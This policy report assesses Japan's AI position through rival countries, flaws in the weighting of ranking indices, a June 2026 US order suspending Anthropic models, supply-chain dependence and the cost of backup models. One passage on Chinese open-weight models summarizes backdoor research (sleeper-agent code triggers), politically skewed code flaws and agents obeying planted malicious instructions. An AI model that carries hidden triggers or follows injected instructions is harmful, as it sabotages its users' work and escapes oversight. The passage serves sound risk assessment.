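The largest known clusters in Japan, South Korea and France each have about 4,000 Blackwell chips, but the countries' plans differ much more. Noetra's cluster would be larger than the one for South Korea's frontier project, but South Korea's total chip orders are much larger than those Japanese operators have announced. The United Arab Emirates is the hardest rival to pass in compute at a single site.

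Japan is weakest in private investment. Even South Korea, which is also short of venture capital, attracted 64% more than Japan in 2025. Britain is the hardest rival to pass. Japan is much stronger in public funding, and both it and South Korea spend far more on domestic developers than Britain does.

Britain is also Japan's strongest rival in research. The gap with South Korea is smaller. Japan and South Korea have similar numbers of leading specialists by Zeki's count, so South Korea's lead at the main conferences seems to come from what its specialists publish.

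Japan leads in chipmaking materials, such as photoresist, and in many types of chipmaking machines. But South Korea makes the memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that have no substitute. In a short crisis, Japan would probably have more leverage from photoresist than the Netherlands would have from ASML's machines.

None of these rivals has robot makers as strong as Japan's. But South Korea uses far more robots relative to its workforce, and according to EconoTimes it has set a target of 20 trillion won (about $15 billion) for investment in manufacturing AI. South Korea poses the most direct challenge to Japan's plan to win in physical AI, because Hyundai and Samsung can both develop robots and buy them for their own factories.

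### Which country analysts name as third

Most analysts who compare models place South Korea third. Kim (2026) says the country holds a "solid third place", mainly because Motif and Upstage had the highest scores outside the United States and China in results that Artificial Analysis published on 26 August. The chip research company SemiAnalysis was impressed that the two startups' models had beaten models more than twice their size from teams backed by large conglomerates. It also found Motif 3 comfortably ahead of two leading American open-weight models, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

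South Korean officials, who have an obvious interest in the claim, repeat it. In November one of them was still citing Artificial Analysis index scores of 63 for the best American model, 60 for the best Chinese one and 47 for the best Korean one. The Korean score came from August, and Artificial Analysis had since replaced that version of the index.

The British government has long called the UK the third-largest AI market in the world, and investment figures support this claim about business. The consultancy BCG does not name a single third country. In October 2026 it put seven countries in its top group, including Britain, Canada, Singapore and, for the first time, Japan and South Korea.

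Motif's score of 47 is a weak basis for ranking a whole country because it comes from one small company and an outdated version of the test. South Korea has a better argument: four of its teams developed models that scored 31 or more in the same month, and the country also makes the memory those models run on. Britain has no domestic model near that level, and France has one company with such a model. Japan has the money and hardware to produce at least one, but had not done so by the end of November 2026.

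## How countries are ranked in AI and where Japan comes

Japan is ninth in the newest edition of Stanford University's AI ranking, outside the top ten in the Global AI Index, and 14th in an index of how ready governments are to use AI. India is third in the Stanford ranking, and Singapore is third in the Global AI Index. South Korea, which probably has better models than either of them, is fourth in the Stanford ranking and fifth in the Global AI Index. These rankings measure different things and weight them differently. The Japanese government has not named a ranking by which to judge its goal.

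### How a composite index works

All three are composite indices, which combine many measurements into one score. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose indicators, such as the number of AI papers or the amount of private investment, and sort them into groups called pillars.
2. Rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets the maximum.
3. Give each indicator a weight, meaning its share of the total.
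4. Multiply each rescaled value by its weight and add up the results.

For a country with the value $x_i$ on indicator $i$, and weights $w_i$ that add up to 100, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

The rescaling causes problems when one country is far ahead of the rest. The table shows private AI investment in 2025 rescaled with zero as the minimum and 100 as the maximum.

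| Country | Investment | Score, all countries | Score without the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 100 | |
| China | $12.4 billion | 4.3 | |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 2.1 | 100 |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1.5 | 75 |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 0.6 | 31 |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | 0.4 | 19 |

Britain attracted more than five times as much investment as Japan but scores less than two points higher when the United States sets the maximum. Differences this small hardly affect the total, so the ranking of countries below the leaders depends mostly on indicators that no country dominates, such as internet speed. An index meant to find the third-placed country should leave out the top two or use a logarithmic scale, on which doubling an amount always adds the same number of points.

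### Three rankings compared

| | Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Global AI Index | Government AI Readiness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 36 | 93 | 195 |
| Japan's rank | 9th | outside the top ten | 14th |
| Japan's earlier ranks | 9th | 12th (2023), 11th (2024) | 9th (2023), 12th (2024) |
| Third place | India | Singapore | South Korea (2024) |
| Points between second and third | 15.4 | about 22 (2024) | about 4 (2024) |
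| Points between third and tenth | 6.0 | about 9 (2024) | about 3.5 (2024) |

#### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition of the index with 42 indicators in eight pillars. Four senior members of the team each weighted the pillars from 0 to 10, and the index uses the median weights. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Education, responsible AI and public opinion got 2 each and diversity 1, partly because the data on several of these were poor. Users can change all the weights on Stanford HAI's website for the tool.

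Multiplying the pillar and indicator weights gives the most points a country could get for each indicator in the ranking for 2023:

| Indicator | Maximum points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Internet speed | 5.1 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| Number of notable AI models | 3.7 |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6 |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 2.2 |

A country therefore got more points for having a national AI strategy than the United States got for all 61 notable models it produced that year. The team counts notable models but doesn't score their quality, so one more would have added about 0.06 points to a country's total, however good it was.

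Measures on which most countries do well are also poor guides to a country's overall strength. WITSA (2026), an IT industry body, found this in its index of 128 economies, which is also named the Global AI Index. The higher the world average on one of the index's seven pillars, the less closely countries' scores on it matched their standing on the other six (rank correlation −0.86).

The newest edition dates from 24 November 2025. According to Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, it adds data for 2024 and trims the set of indicators. The top ten scores come from Ullah, in *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*:

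| Rank | Country | Score for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 |
| 2 | China | 36.95 |
| 3 | India | 21.59 |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 |
| 6 | Singapore | 16.43 |
| 7 | Spain | 16.37 |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 16.06 |
| 9 | Japan | 16.04 |
| 10 | Canada | 15.56 |

Only 1.7 points separate fourth place from tenth. Japan would need 1.2 more points to pass South Korea but more than 5.5 to pass India. Japan scored 18.47 for 2023 in the earlier edition. Its lower score for 2024 does not mean that it did less in AI that year, because the indicators changed and every country's score depends on how far ahead the leader is.

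The change of method also changed the rankings for earlier years. The new edition ranks India seventh and Britain sixth for 2023, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The previous edition ranked them fourth and third for that year. If Japan's government used this ranking as its test, Japan could gain or lose third place because Stanford had revised its method.

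Japan did much better on research and infrastructure alone. It ranked fourth on Stanford's innovation sub-index for 2023, behind the United States, China and India, with 16.96 points. Spain, in tenth place, had 11.18.

Missing data make Japan's overall score especially uncertain. The team had figures for only 71% of the indicators for Japan in 2023, compared with 81% for South Korea and 98% for Britain, and filled the gaps with the median of all countries. Japan's missing indicators probably include five from LinkedIn and three counts related to foundation models, which together carry about 14% of the total weight. If Japan's true values on these eight averaged 20 points above or below the medians, its overall score would be off by almost 3 points, more than the difference between Japan's and South Korea's scores that year.

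#### The Global AI Index

The British media company Tortoise created the Global AI Index, and *The Observer*, a newspaper it bought, now publishes it. The newest edition groups 108 indicators into three pillars, according to Taiwan News. The implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, innovation covers research and development, and investment covers the commercial ecosystem and government strategy. In early editions, research and the commercial ecosystem together made up about half of the total weight.

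Singapore is third because the index also counts activity relative to a country's size. The next seven countries are Britain, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Japan was just outside the top ten in 2024, when China had about 54 points, Singapore 32 and tenth-placed India 24. The Emirates has since entered the top ten and India has dropped out, but Japan is still outside it.

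#### The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how well governments can use AI in public services. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) gives the Asian results. China was sixth with 75.55 points, followed by Singapore and South Korea, and Japan was six places further down.

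UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that in 2024 Oxford Insights averaged its 40 indicators within groups, then the groups within three pillars, and then the pillars. Indicators can still have different weights under this method, because one that is alone in its group counts four times as much as one that shares an equally weighted group with three others.

The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars, including resilience and the government's own use of AI. South Korea fell from third to eighth, although it scored 96 points for policy capacity, more than the first-placed United States, according to Asia Business Daily. China rose from 23rd to sixth. Governments rarely change that much in a year, so the new method probably explains much of both moves, and perhaps some of Japan's fall from 12th to 14th.

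Japan is also weak but improving in digital government generally. It scored 0.67 on the OECD's index for 2025, below the average of 0.70 but 0.19 higher than in 2023.

### How the choice of indicators changes the order

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in a Chinese index than in Stanford's. China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, a gap of about 18 points, compared with 42 in Stanford's index. Both institutions use about 40 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the Chinese index covers 46 countries and that the third-placed country is 20.5 points behind China.

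One unusual year can also change a country's rank. Britain's score for AI venture capital in the Chinese index rose by almost 35 points in 2025. If all 41 indicators had equal weight, that alone would add 0.85 points to Britain's total. A gain of 0.85 points would lift Japan from ninth to fifth in Stanford's newest ranking.

Rankings that use unusual indicators can produce almost any order. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece that ranks AI economies rather than AI capability, puts China first, South Korea second, Sweden third, Japan seventh and the United States tenth. Japan is only 2.7 points behind Sweden. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which ranks the policies and practices of 80 countries, places Japan among the five leaders. Neither result has much to do with Japan's ability to build or run advanced AI.

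### A worked example with invented scores

The scores below are invented, because no index gives a full set of comparable scores for Japan, South Korea and Britain on compute, models, research and chip supply. They only roughly follow the countries' known strengths.

| | Compute | Models | Research | Chip supply | Equal weights | Weights of 10, 40, 40 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 10 | 15 | 70 | **28.75** | 19.0 |
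| South Korea | 15 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 27.5 | 23.0 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20.5 | **26.2** |

With equal weights, Japan's total is

$$0.25 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 15 + 0.25 \times 70 = 28.75$$

and Japan comes first of the three. With most of the weight on models and research, Japan comes last and Britain first.

Which country ranks third, behind the United States and China, depends on how much weight chip supply gets. If compute, models and research share the remaining weight equally, Britain is third when chip supply counts for less than about 11%, South Korea when it counts for between 11% and 18%, and Japan when it counts for more. Nobody can say objectively whether 10% or 20% is right, so an official in any of the three countries could choose a defensible weight that puts their own country third.

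Adding scores also lets a country make up for a weakness in one part with strength in another. In the example, Japan's 70 for chip supply offsets its 10 for models. The United Nations reduces this effect in its Human Development Index by multiplying the component scores and taking a root. The same calculation here, with equal weights, gives South Korea 23.6, Japan 21.4 and Britain 17.6. A country that wants to rely less on others probably needs to be adequate in every part, so multiplication suits Japan's goal better than addition.

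### Totals, old data and missing strengths

Ranking countries per person rather than by total favors small ones. Luxembourg led Stanford's per-person ranking for 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, while the United States has the most in total.

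Totals are better than per-person figures for judging national power, because training a large model takes the same number of chips in a country of 600,000 people as in one of 120 million. Totals should also favor Japan, which has more people than any other country in Stanford's top ten except India, China and the United States, so ninth place is a rather poor result.

Spending on research in all fields shows how much total and per-person comparisons can differ. Japan ranked third in total spending in 2024 with ¥22.1 trillion, ahead of Germany with ¥18.3 trillion and South Korea with ¥15.3 trillion, according to a *Nikkei* report relayed by the Chinese newspaper 参考消息 in *日本发布排名* (2026). But South Korea spent more per person, about ¥300,000 compared with about ¥180,000 in Japan.

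The data are also old. The newest Stanford scores cover 2024, before SoftBank installed its Blackwell chips and South Korea began its national model competition. Stanford HAI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026. If it keeps publishing about eleven months after the end of the year it measures, a model that Noetra released in spring 2027 would first affect the scores in late 2028.

Japan's strongest position in the AI supply chain, in chipmaking materials and equipment, barely counts in Stanford's index. The 2024 edition had one indicator for chip exports, which covered diodes, transistors and similar devices but not photoresist, blank wafers or chipmaking machines. The indicator had no data for 2023, so Stanford divided its weight between the indicators for supercomputers and internet speed.

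But the index also overstates Japan's standing in computing power, because it relies on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which counts Fugaku in full and omits most of the largest American AI clusters.

### Observable tests of the goal

The government could judge progress toward its goal more reliably with a few separate tests than with any existing index. Each test needs a public source and a result that does not depend on any choice of weights. The tests below cover Japan's rank, not its reliance on other countries. "Rivals" means all countries except the United States and China.

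| Field | Proposed test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The best model trained from scratch in Japan scores higher than any rival's on the same version of an independent index, for a full year | behind South Korea and France |
| Compute | Japanese operators run more H100-equivalents at home than any rival's operators do in theirs | no reliable national totals |
| Research | Japan ranks third in AI papers among the most-cited 10% | an official target for fiscal 2035 |
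| Chip supply | A factory in Japan sells AI data center chips in volume, and Japanese companies keep more than half of the photoresist and wafer markets | only the part about materials met |
| Physical AI | Japanese makers have more than 30% of the world market for AI robots | an official target for 2040; 11.7% of service robots in 2022 |
| Use | A larger share of companies use AI than in any rival country, in a survey with the same questions everywhere | behind Germany in fiscal 2024 |

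Fiscal 2030 would be a sensible date for a first full check, because Noetra's plan runs until then. The research and robot targets have later deadlines, but the government could publish Japan's position every year.

The government could combine the tests by comparing Japan with each rival separately and calling Japan third if it wins more tests than it loses against every one. The size of the American lead would not affect the result, and a very high score in chip materials would count as only one win. Counting every test equally is still a choice of weights, but outsiders could easily see and criticize it. On present evidence, Japan would probably lose to South Korea, which is ahead in models and at the main research conferences and already produces advanced processors.

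The consultancy BCG now counts Japan among its "AI pioneers", according to *한국, 미국·중국·영국 등 6개국과 'AI 준비도' 최상위 평가* (박, 2026). If the goal is only to belong to a leading group, Japan may already have met it. The government therefore has to decide whether it wants third place or a place in the leading group before it chooses any tests.

The compute test would also need new data. The government could collect the data for Japan by asking data center operators to report how many AI chips of each type they run and who owns them. It would still need estimates for other countries, at least until their governments published similar figures.

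## What "AI autonomy" means and where Japan depends on others

Japan depends on foreign companies at every layer of AI, but it could lose American models and cloud services fastest, because a supplier can switch them off within hours. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable models, and Japanese users lost access to them for nearly three weeks. The Japanese government's definition of autonomy doesn't require the country to make everything itself, and Japan could probably meet it for much less than it is spending to catch up in chips and models.

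### The official definition

AI autonomy is the ability to choose, run and keep running AI without depending too heavily on any one country or company. In its mid-2026 draft AI Basic Plan, the Japanese government uses "AI sovereignty" to mean autonomy combined with indispensability (having what other countries need). It calls this sovereignty "open" because it wants to divide the work with friendly countries and keep Japanese systems compatible with theirs.

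The government wants some autonomy at every layer, from minerals to software, and more in public administration, defense and critical infrastructure. In these fields, it wants Japan to be able to operate the computing power, data platforms, models and applications itself, and to keep them working if a foreign supplier cuts Japan off. One method in the draft is to manage several models together, so that work can continue if one becomes unavailable.

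The draft does not specify how much dependence is "excessive". The time needed to replace a supplier is a better measure than market share. A ministry that buys 90% of its AI from one company is fairly safe if it can switch in a day, while a ministry that buys only 20% from that company may be in trouble if nothing else can do the same job.

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

"Sovereign AI" usually means a general model that a country has trained itself. The LDP argued in its May 2026 White Paper that this goal is too narrow, because a country with its own model can still depend on others for chips, cloud services, data and communications. The party defines AI sovereignty as neither full domestic production nor full dependence, which News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* describes as a middle course. The article names Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of parliament,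 as a central figure in compiling the paper.

Under this approach, Japan would decide field by field what to control. It would secure its own data, computing power and models, or at least alternatives to foreign ones, for defense, critical infrastructure, administration and advanced research. Other users could buy the best technology from anywhere. The LDP applies the same reasoning to data centers. It considers it important to process sensitive data and control machines in real time from data centers in Japan, but would let some other work run abroad.

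The LDP also worries about a model's goals and the priority given to its values, since a developer chooses these for all its users. It wants Japanese users to be able to compare several models and several ways of evaluating them.

The LDP is not consistent on this point. The same paper asks the economy ministry to use the program that funds Noetra for developing AI agents that match the world's top model on the Artificial Analysis index by 2027. Japan would have to close a gap of perhaps two years in little more than one. The target also looks a lot like the race for a national general model that the party had just called an insufficient strategy.

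### Nippon Ishin and the Defense Ministry

Nippon Ishin, the LDP's coalition partner, uses "autonomy" and "indispensability" differently from the Basic Plan. In its June 2026 proposal, the party calls for raising Japan's strategic autonomy and the "strategic indispensability" of the alliance with the United States, meaning that Japan should become an ally the United States cannot do without. The Basic Plan's goal is for the whole world to need Japan's technology.

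Nippon Ishin also wants the government to buy drones and other unmanned equipment only from Japan and its allies, because of supply chain, cybersecurity and espionage risks. Japan's only treaty ally is the United States, so this rule would reduce dependence on China but could increase dependence on American companies.

In its November 2026 AI vision, the Defense Ministry plans to select its AI systems independently and keep improving them, according to The Straits Times. The ministry also wants Japan to make its own decisions and manage its critical data even when its systems work with those of allies. The LDP proposed a similar division in May, with some command systems connecting to an ally's advanced software while Japan controls where sensitive data is stored and who can see it.

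The ministry aims only to avoid depending on a single vendor, while the Basic Plan also aims to avoid depending on a single country. If the ministry used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would have three vendors, but a single order from the US government could cut off its access to all three.

To see how much this matters, suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of a long failure of its own, and each supplier country has a 3% chance per year of ordering its companies to stop serving Japan. Suppose also that these events are independent. Both numbers are invented.

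| Suppliers | Chance per year of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| One company | $1 - 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 7.9\%$ |
| Two companies in the same country | $1 - 0.97 \times (1 - 0.05^2) \approx 3.2\%$ |
| Two companies in different countries | $0.079^2 \approx 0.6\%$ |

A second American supplier removes more than half of the risk in this example. A supplier from another country removes more than nine tenths.

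The security documents may give the government a way to look for such weak points. The November draft includes continuous joint risk assessments by the government and companies, according to Newtalk's summary of the *Sankei* report. It also puts more emphasis on developing domestic industry than the LDP did in May.

### The American withdrawal order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm in Washington (early Saturday morning in Tokyo), Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

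The letter did not include details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

The department used an "is informed" requirement under American export law, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Officials tell a company by letter that it needs a license for particular exports. They do not have to publish a rule first, so foreign customers may get no warning. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export law to the mere use of a model. Lawyers have not settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

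The department eased the order on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, but the government still had not explained its reasons (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

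#### What Japanese users lost

Most Japanese customers probably lost little. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June, so few companies could have reorganized their work around it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's other models, which all stayed available.

Organizations that used Mythos for cyber defense had more to lose. Mythos models can find unknown software flaws that defenders want to fix before attackers discover them. *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos* (Sakamaki, 2026) reported that three major Japanese banks expected to get an earlier version, Mythos Preview, as soon as the end of May. By 16 June the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use Mythos, according to a reporter's question in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

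The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so banks still using it may have noticed no change. Any that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks if they were on Lutnick's list, and for almost three if they were not. Other allies were in the same position. Many foreign governments already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

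Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, asked the United States to explain the suspension (ABC Color, *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*, 2026). Her request suggests that Japan did not know the reasons in advance, even though the two countries' finance ministries had been cooperating on this risk.

The Japanese company Sakana AI launched a model in June that it presented as an alternative to the banned ones (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). The Chinese company 360 Security did the same. The quick launches are good evidence of demand, but weak evidence that either model could do the same work as Mythos.

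#### Whether it could happen again

A longer or broader order would hurt much more, especially once companies let AI agents handle payments, ordering and maintenance. The June order was short partly because it also cut off Americans. If American developers start reliably checking their users' nationality, a future order could apply only to foreigners and last longer. The list of trusted partners was already a step in that direction.

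OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Japanese users can therefore expect some delays and restrictions on new American models, even if relations between the two governments stay good.

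### Japan's dependence layer by layer

The replacement times below are rough estimates for a case in which only the suppliers in the second column stop selling and Japan treats the problem as urgent.

| Layer | Main foreign suppliers | What would stop | Time to replace | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China | production of some chipmaking machines and motors, once stocks ran out | 5–10 years for heavy rare earths | stockpile |
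| Energy | Australia for gas and coal, the Middle East for oil | some power supply, within weeks | weeks to months, at high prices | existing nuclear reactors, more fuel storage |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US), TSMC (Taiwan), SK Hynix (South Korea) | new clusters, but not existing ones | 5 years or more | more chips in Japan, with priority for essential users |
| Data centers | foreign owners, Taiwanese server makers | new sites and some repairs | 1–3 years | Japanese operators and spare parts for essential sites |
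| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US) | many company and government systems, at once | 1–3 years | a second copy of essential systems with a Japanese provider |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US) | chatbots and agents, at once | days for simple uses, months for agents, no equal substitute | a downloaded open-weight model, tested in advance |
| Applications | Microsoft and other American software companies | office work and data systems, at once or when licenses expire | 1–3 years | regular copies of the data in open formats |
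| People | foreign companies' engineers | updates, repairs and new development, gradually | 5–10 years | a small permanent team that can run and retrain open-weight models |

#### Minerals and energy

Physical supplies usually run out slowly, which gives a government time to react. Japan's oil reserves, for example, last for months. Liquefied natural gas, which generates about a third of Japan's electricity, is an exception. It slowly evaporates in storage, so power companies normally keep only two or three weeks' worth.

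In March 2026, after the crisis in the Middle East had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Finance Ministry told other G7 governments that Japan gets 90% of its crude oil from the region. The danger to AI is smaller than this figure suggests, because oil produces only a small part of Japan's electricity and only roughly a tenth of Japan's gas comes from the Middle East. A supply shortage in the region would still make all fuel more expensive.

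A nuclear reactor can run for about a year on one load of fuel, so restarting an idle reactor would protect data centers' power supply better than adding another gas storage tank. The LDP recommends a mix of nuclear, fossil and renewable power so that Japan does not depend too much on any one source.

#### Chips and data centers

Japan's existing AI chips would keep working if Nvidia stopped deliveries. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, 73% would still run after three years ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). But by then the rest of the world would be using much larger and faster systems.

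Spare chips stored in a warehouse lose value too quickly to be a good safeguard. It would be cheaper for companies to use the chips every day under contracts that give hospitals, ministries and the military priority in an emergency. Mineral stockpiles don't have this problem because minerals such as gallium don't become obsolete.

Foreign ownership of data center buildings is a smaller risk than it looks, because an Australian or American landlord cannot take a building in Inzai out of the country, and Japanese authorities could act to keep it operating. The servers inside are harder to replace. The LDP wants Japan to develop and make servers at home and to secure basic parts for them, such as power supplies, older types of chips and cooling equipment.

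#### Cloud services and applications

A cloud company can stop a customer's service from abroad even if the servers are in Japan. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil company in India, because of European sanctions. It restored them within about a week, after Nayara went to court.

Japan's government has little protection against such a step. Four of the five companies the Digital Agency has selected for its Government Cloud are American, and the fifth, Sakura Internet, is much smaller. Moving a large system from one provider to another often takes more than a year because programmers have built it around one company's databases and security tools.

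The American government is very unlikely to cut off Japan's access to cloud services, because doing so would wreck the foreign business of some of the largest American companies. But a cutoff would do more damage in the first week than the loss of any other layer except electricity, so a second copy of Japan's tax, health and payment systems is worth paying for.

Among applications, the LDP worries most about software that collects a company's scattered records and prepares them for AI. A few foreign companies dominate this market, and the LDP wants more support for Japanese alternatives. It sees a similar danger in self-driving software, because foreign systems learn more about Japanese roads the more they drive on them. Carmakers could then find it harder each year to switch away from those systems.

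### What a backup for the government's AI would cost

The cheapest protection against losing access to a model is to download another one. Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The chips to run it cost more, but not very much.

Suppose that all 180,000 officials with access to Gennai, the government's AI platform, each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. That is $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ tokens. Mistral Large 4 activates 49 billion parameters per token, and running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so the average load is

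$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{10} \times 2 \times 4.9 \times 10^{10}}{28{,}800\ \text{seconds}} \approx 6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

Chips often run at only around 10% of their peak speed when they serve many separate users. At that rate, the government would need about 600 H100-equivalents, or 1,800 with enough spare capacity for busy hours. The larger figure is a fifth of SoftBank's CHIE-4 cluster. About 740 Blackwell chips would provide that capacity, for about $62 million (roughly ¥10 billion) at recent American costs.

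Officials would notice the difference, because Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as high as the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. The backup could summarize documents and answer routine questions, but many agent tasks would have to wait or go back to people. Agents would also need far more than 100,000 tokens a day, so the cost would rise with use.

### Building everything important at home

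Some people in government and industry, including the backers of Noetra and Rapidus, want Japan to make its own chips and train its own large models. Their best arguments are that a model with a known history is more secure and that engineers gain skills by training it.

The two projects could cost about ¥8 trillion in total, and both would still depend on foreign chips or machines. To become self-sufficient, Japan would also have to develop its own extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took ASML about two decades, and start making high-bandwidth memory.

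Cybersecurity poses a more serious problem, because domestic control makes Japanese banks less safe if attackers use the best models in the world and the banks defend themselves with one that is two years older. The LDP treats AI-based cyber defense as a precondition for the rest of its strategy, but Japan can't get the best tools for it at home. Advocates of domestic models can answer that Japan should use foreign models for as long as it can and keep its own in reserve. That is sensible, but it abandons most of the case for building everything domestically.

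### Combining allied and open models under Japanese control

The LDP, the Cabinet Office and the Defense Ministry all lean toward a mixture in which Japanese users would normally rent the best American models, while essential services would keep open-weight or domestic models ready on machines in Japan. The extra cost is mainly for chips, duplicate testing and staff. Even ten times the capacity in the Gennai example would cost about ¥100 billion, a quarter of Noetra's first-year grant.

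This approach works only as well as the backup model, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 15 points ahead of the best American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and Japan has to decide whether that lead is worth the security risk.

Many people confuse the risk of a Chinese app with that of a Chinese open-weight model. Someone who types a secret into DeepSeek's app sends it to China. A ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated servers does not. But the model's behavior can still be dangerous in several ways:

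- **Hidden triggers.** Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, as they reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). No one has publicly shown such a trigger in a major Chinese model, but current tests could easily miss one.
- **Political side effects.** The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. This may be an accident of political training, not sabotage, but the customer gets bad code either way.
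- **Weak defenses.** The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

Both organizations that tested DeepSeek are American. The models they tested are more than a year old, so newer Chinese models may do better. American models could also contain hidden behavior, but China is the country Japan's military most often plans against.

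A reasonable compromise is to allow Chinese open-weight models for work, such as sorting public comments, that people check and that has no connection to important systems. Power stations, the military and anyone writing security software should use other models as backups, even if they are weaker. The LDP's plan to compare several models would help, because two models from different countries are unlikely to insert the same flaw in the same place.

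### Accepting dependence and bargaining with chip materials

Japan could also accept its dependence on foreign models and rely on foreign chipmakers' need for its products. None of the main parties proposes this as its only strategy, but indispensability rests on the same reasoning. In its White Paper, the LDP puts Japan's share of the world market at 53% for the main chip materials and 28% for chipmaking equipment, and wants to use such strengths to gain influence.

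This is by far the cheapest choice, because Japanese companies already make these products at a profit. The government would mainly have to help them stay ahead. This choice would also leave more money for using AI, which probably matters more for the economy than where the AI comes from.

The June order is strong evidence against Japan relying only on its importance to the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and South Korea are at least as hard to replace in that chain, and their citizens lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when everyone else did. American officials were worried about a product and weren't trying to punish any of these countries, so there was nothing to bargain over.

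An American company can disable a model in an evening, while a chip factory would take weeks or months to run out of Japanese photoresist if Japan stopped exporting it. Japan's bargaining power may discourage a government from planning a long embargo, but it can't keep a hospital's AI running in the first days of a cutoff.

### The minimum that would meet the government's definition

For administration, defense and critical infrastructure, the draft Basic Plan requires choice, the ability to operate AI and continued operation after a cutoff. Japan could meet this standard with a few conditions that outsiders can check:

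1. Every essential service that uses AI has models from at least two countries available, and the weights of at least one of them are stored in Japan.
2. A Japanese operator has enough chips in Japan to run that model without a foreign cloud account or a license check abroad.
3. The staff have practiced the switch and know how long it takes and which tasks the backup cannot do.
4. The operator has spare parts for about a year and a secure supply of electricity.

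To be indispensable, Japan has to keep at least a few products that others would need years to replace. Photoresist and Ajinomoto's insulating film already qualify.

None of this requires a frontier model, a 2-nanometer factory or third place in the world. Japan could also reach third place and still fail the test, for example if Noetra trained an excellent model but hospitals and ministries had never practiced switching to it.

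Gennai probably comes closest to meeting the conditions today. The LDP calls it a concrete model of AI sovereignty because officials can choose between models from different suppliers, several of them Japanese. But the early version reportedly ran on Amazon's cloud, so switching models would not have kept it working if Amazon had withdrawn. NTT's tsuzumi 2, which a hospital can run on a single chip in its own building, would meet the second condition more easily.

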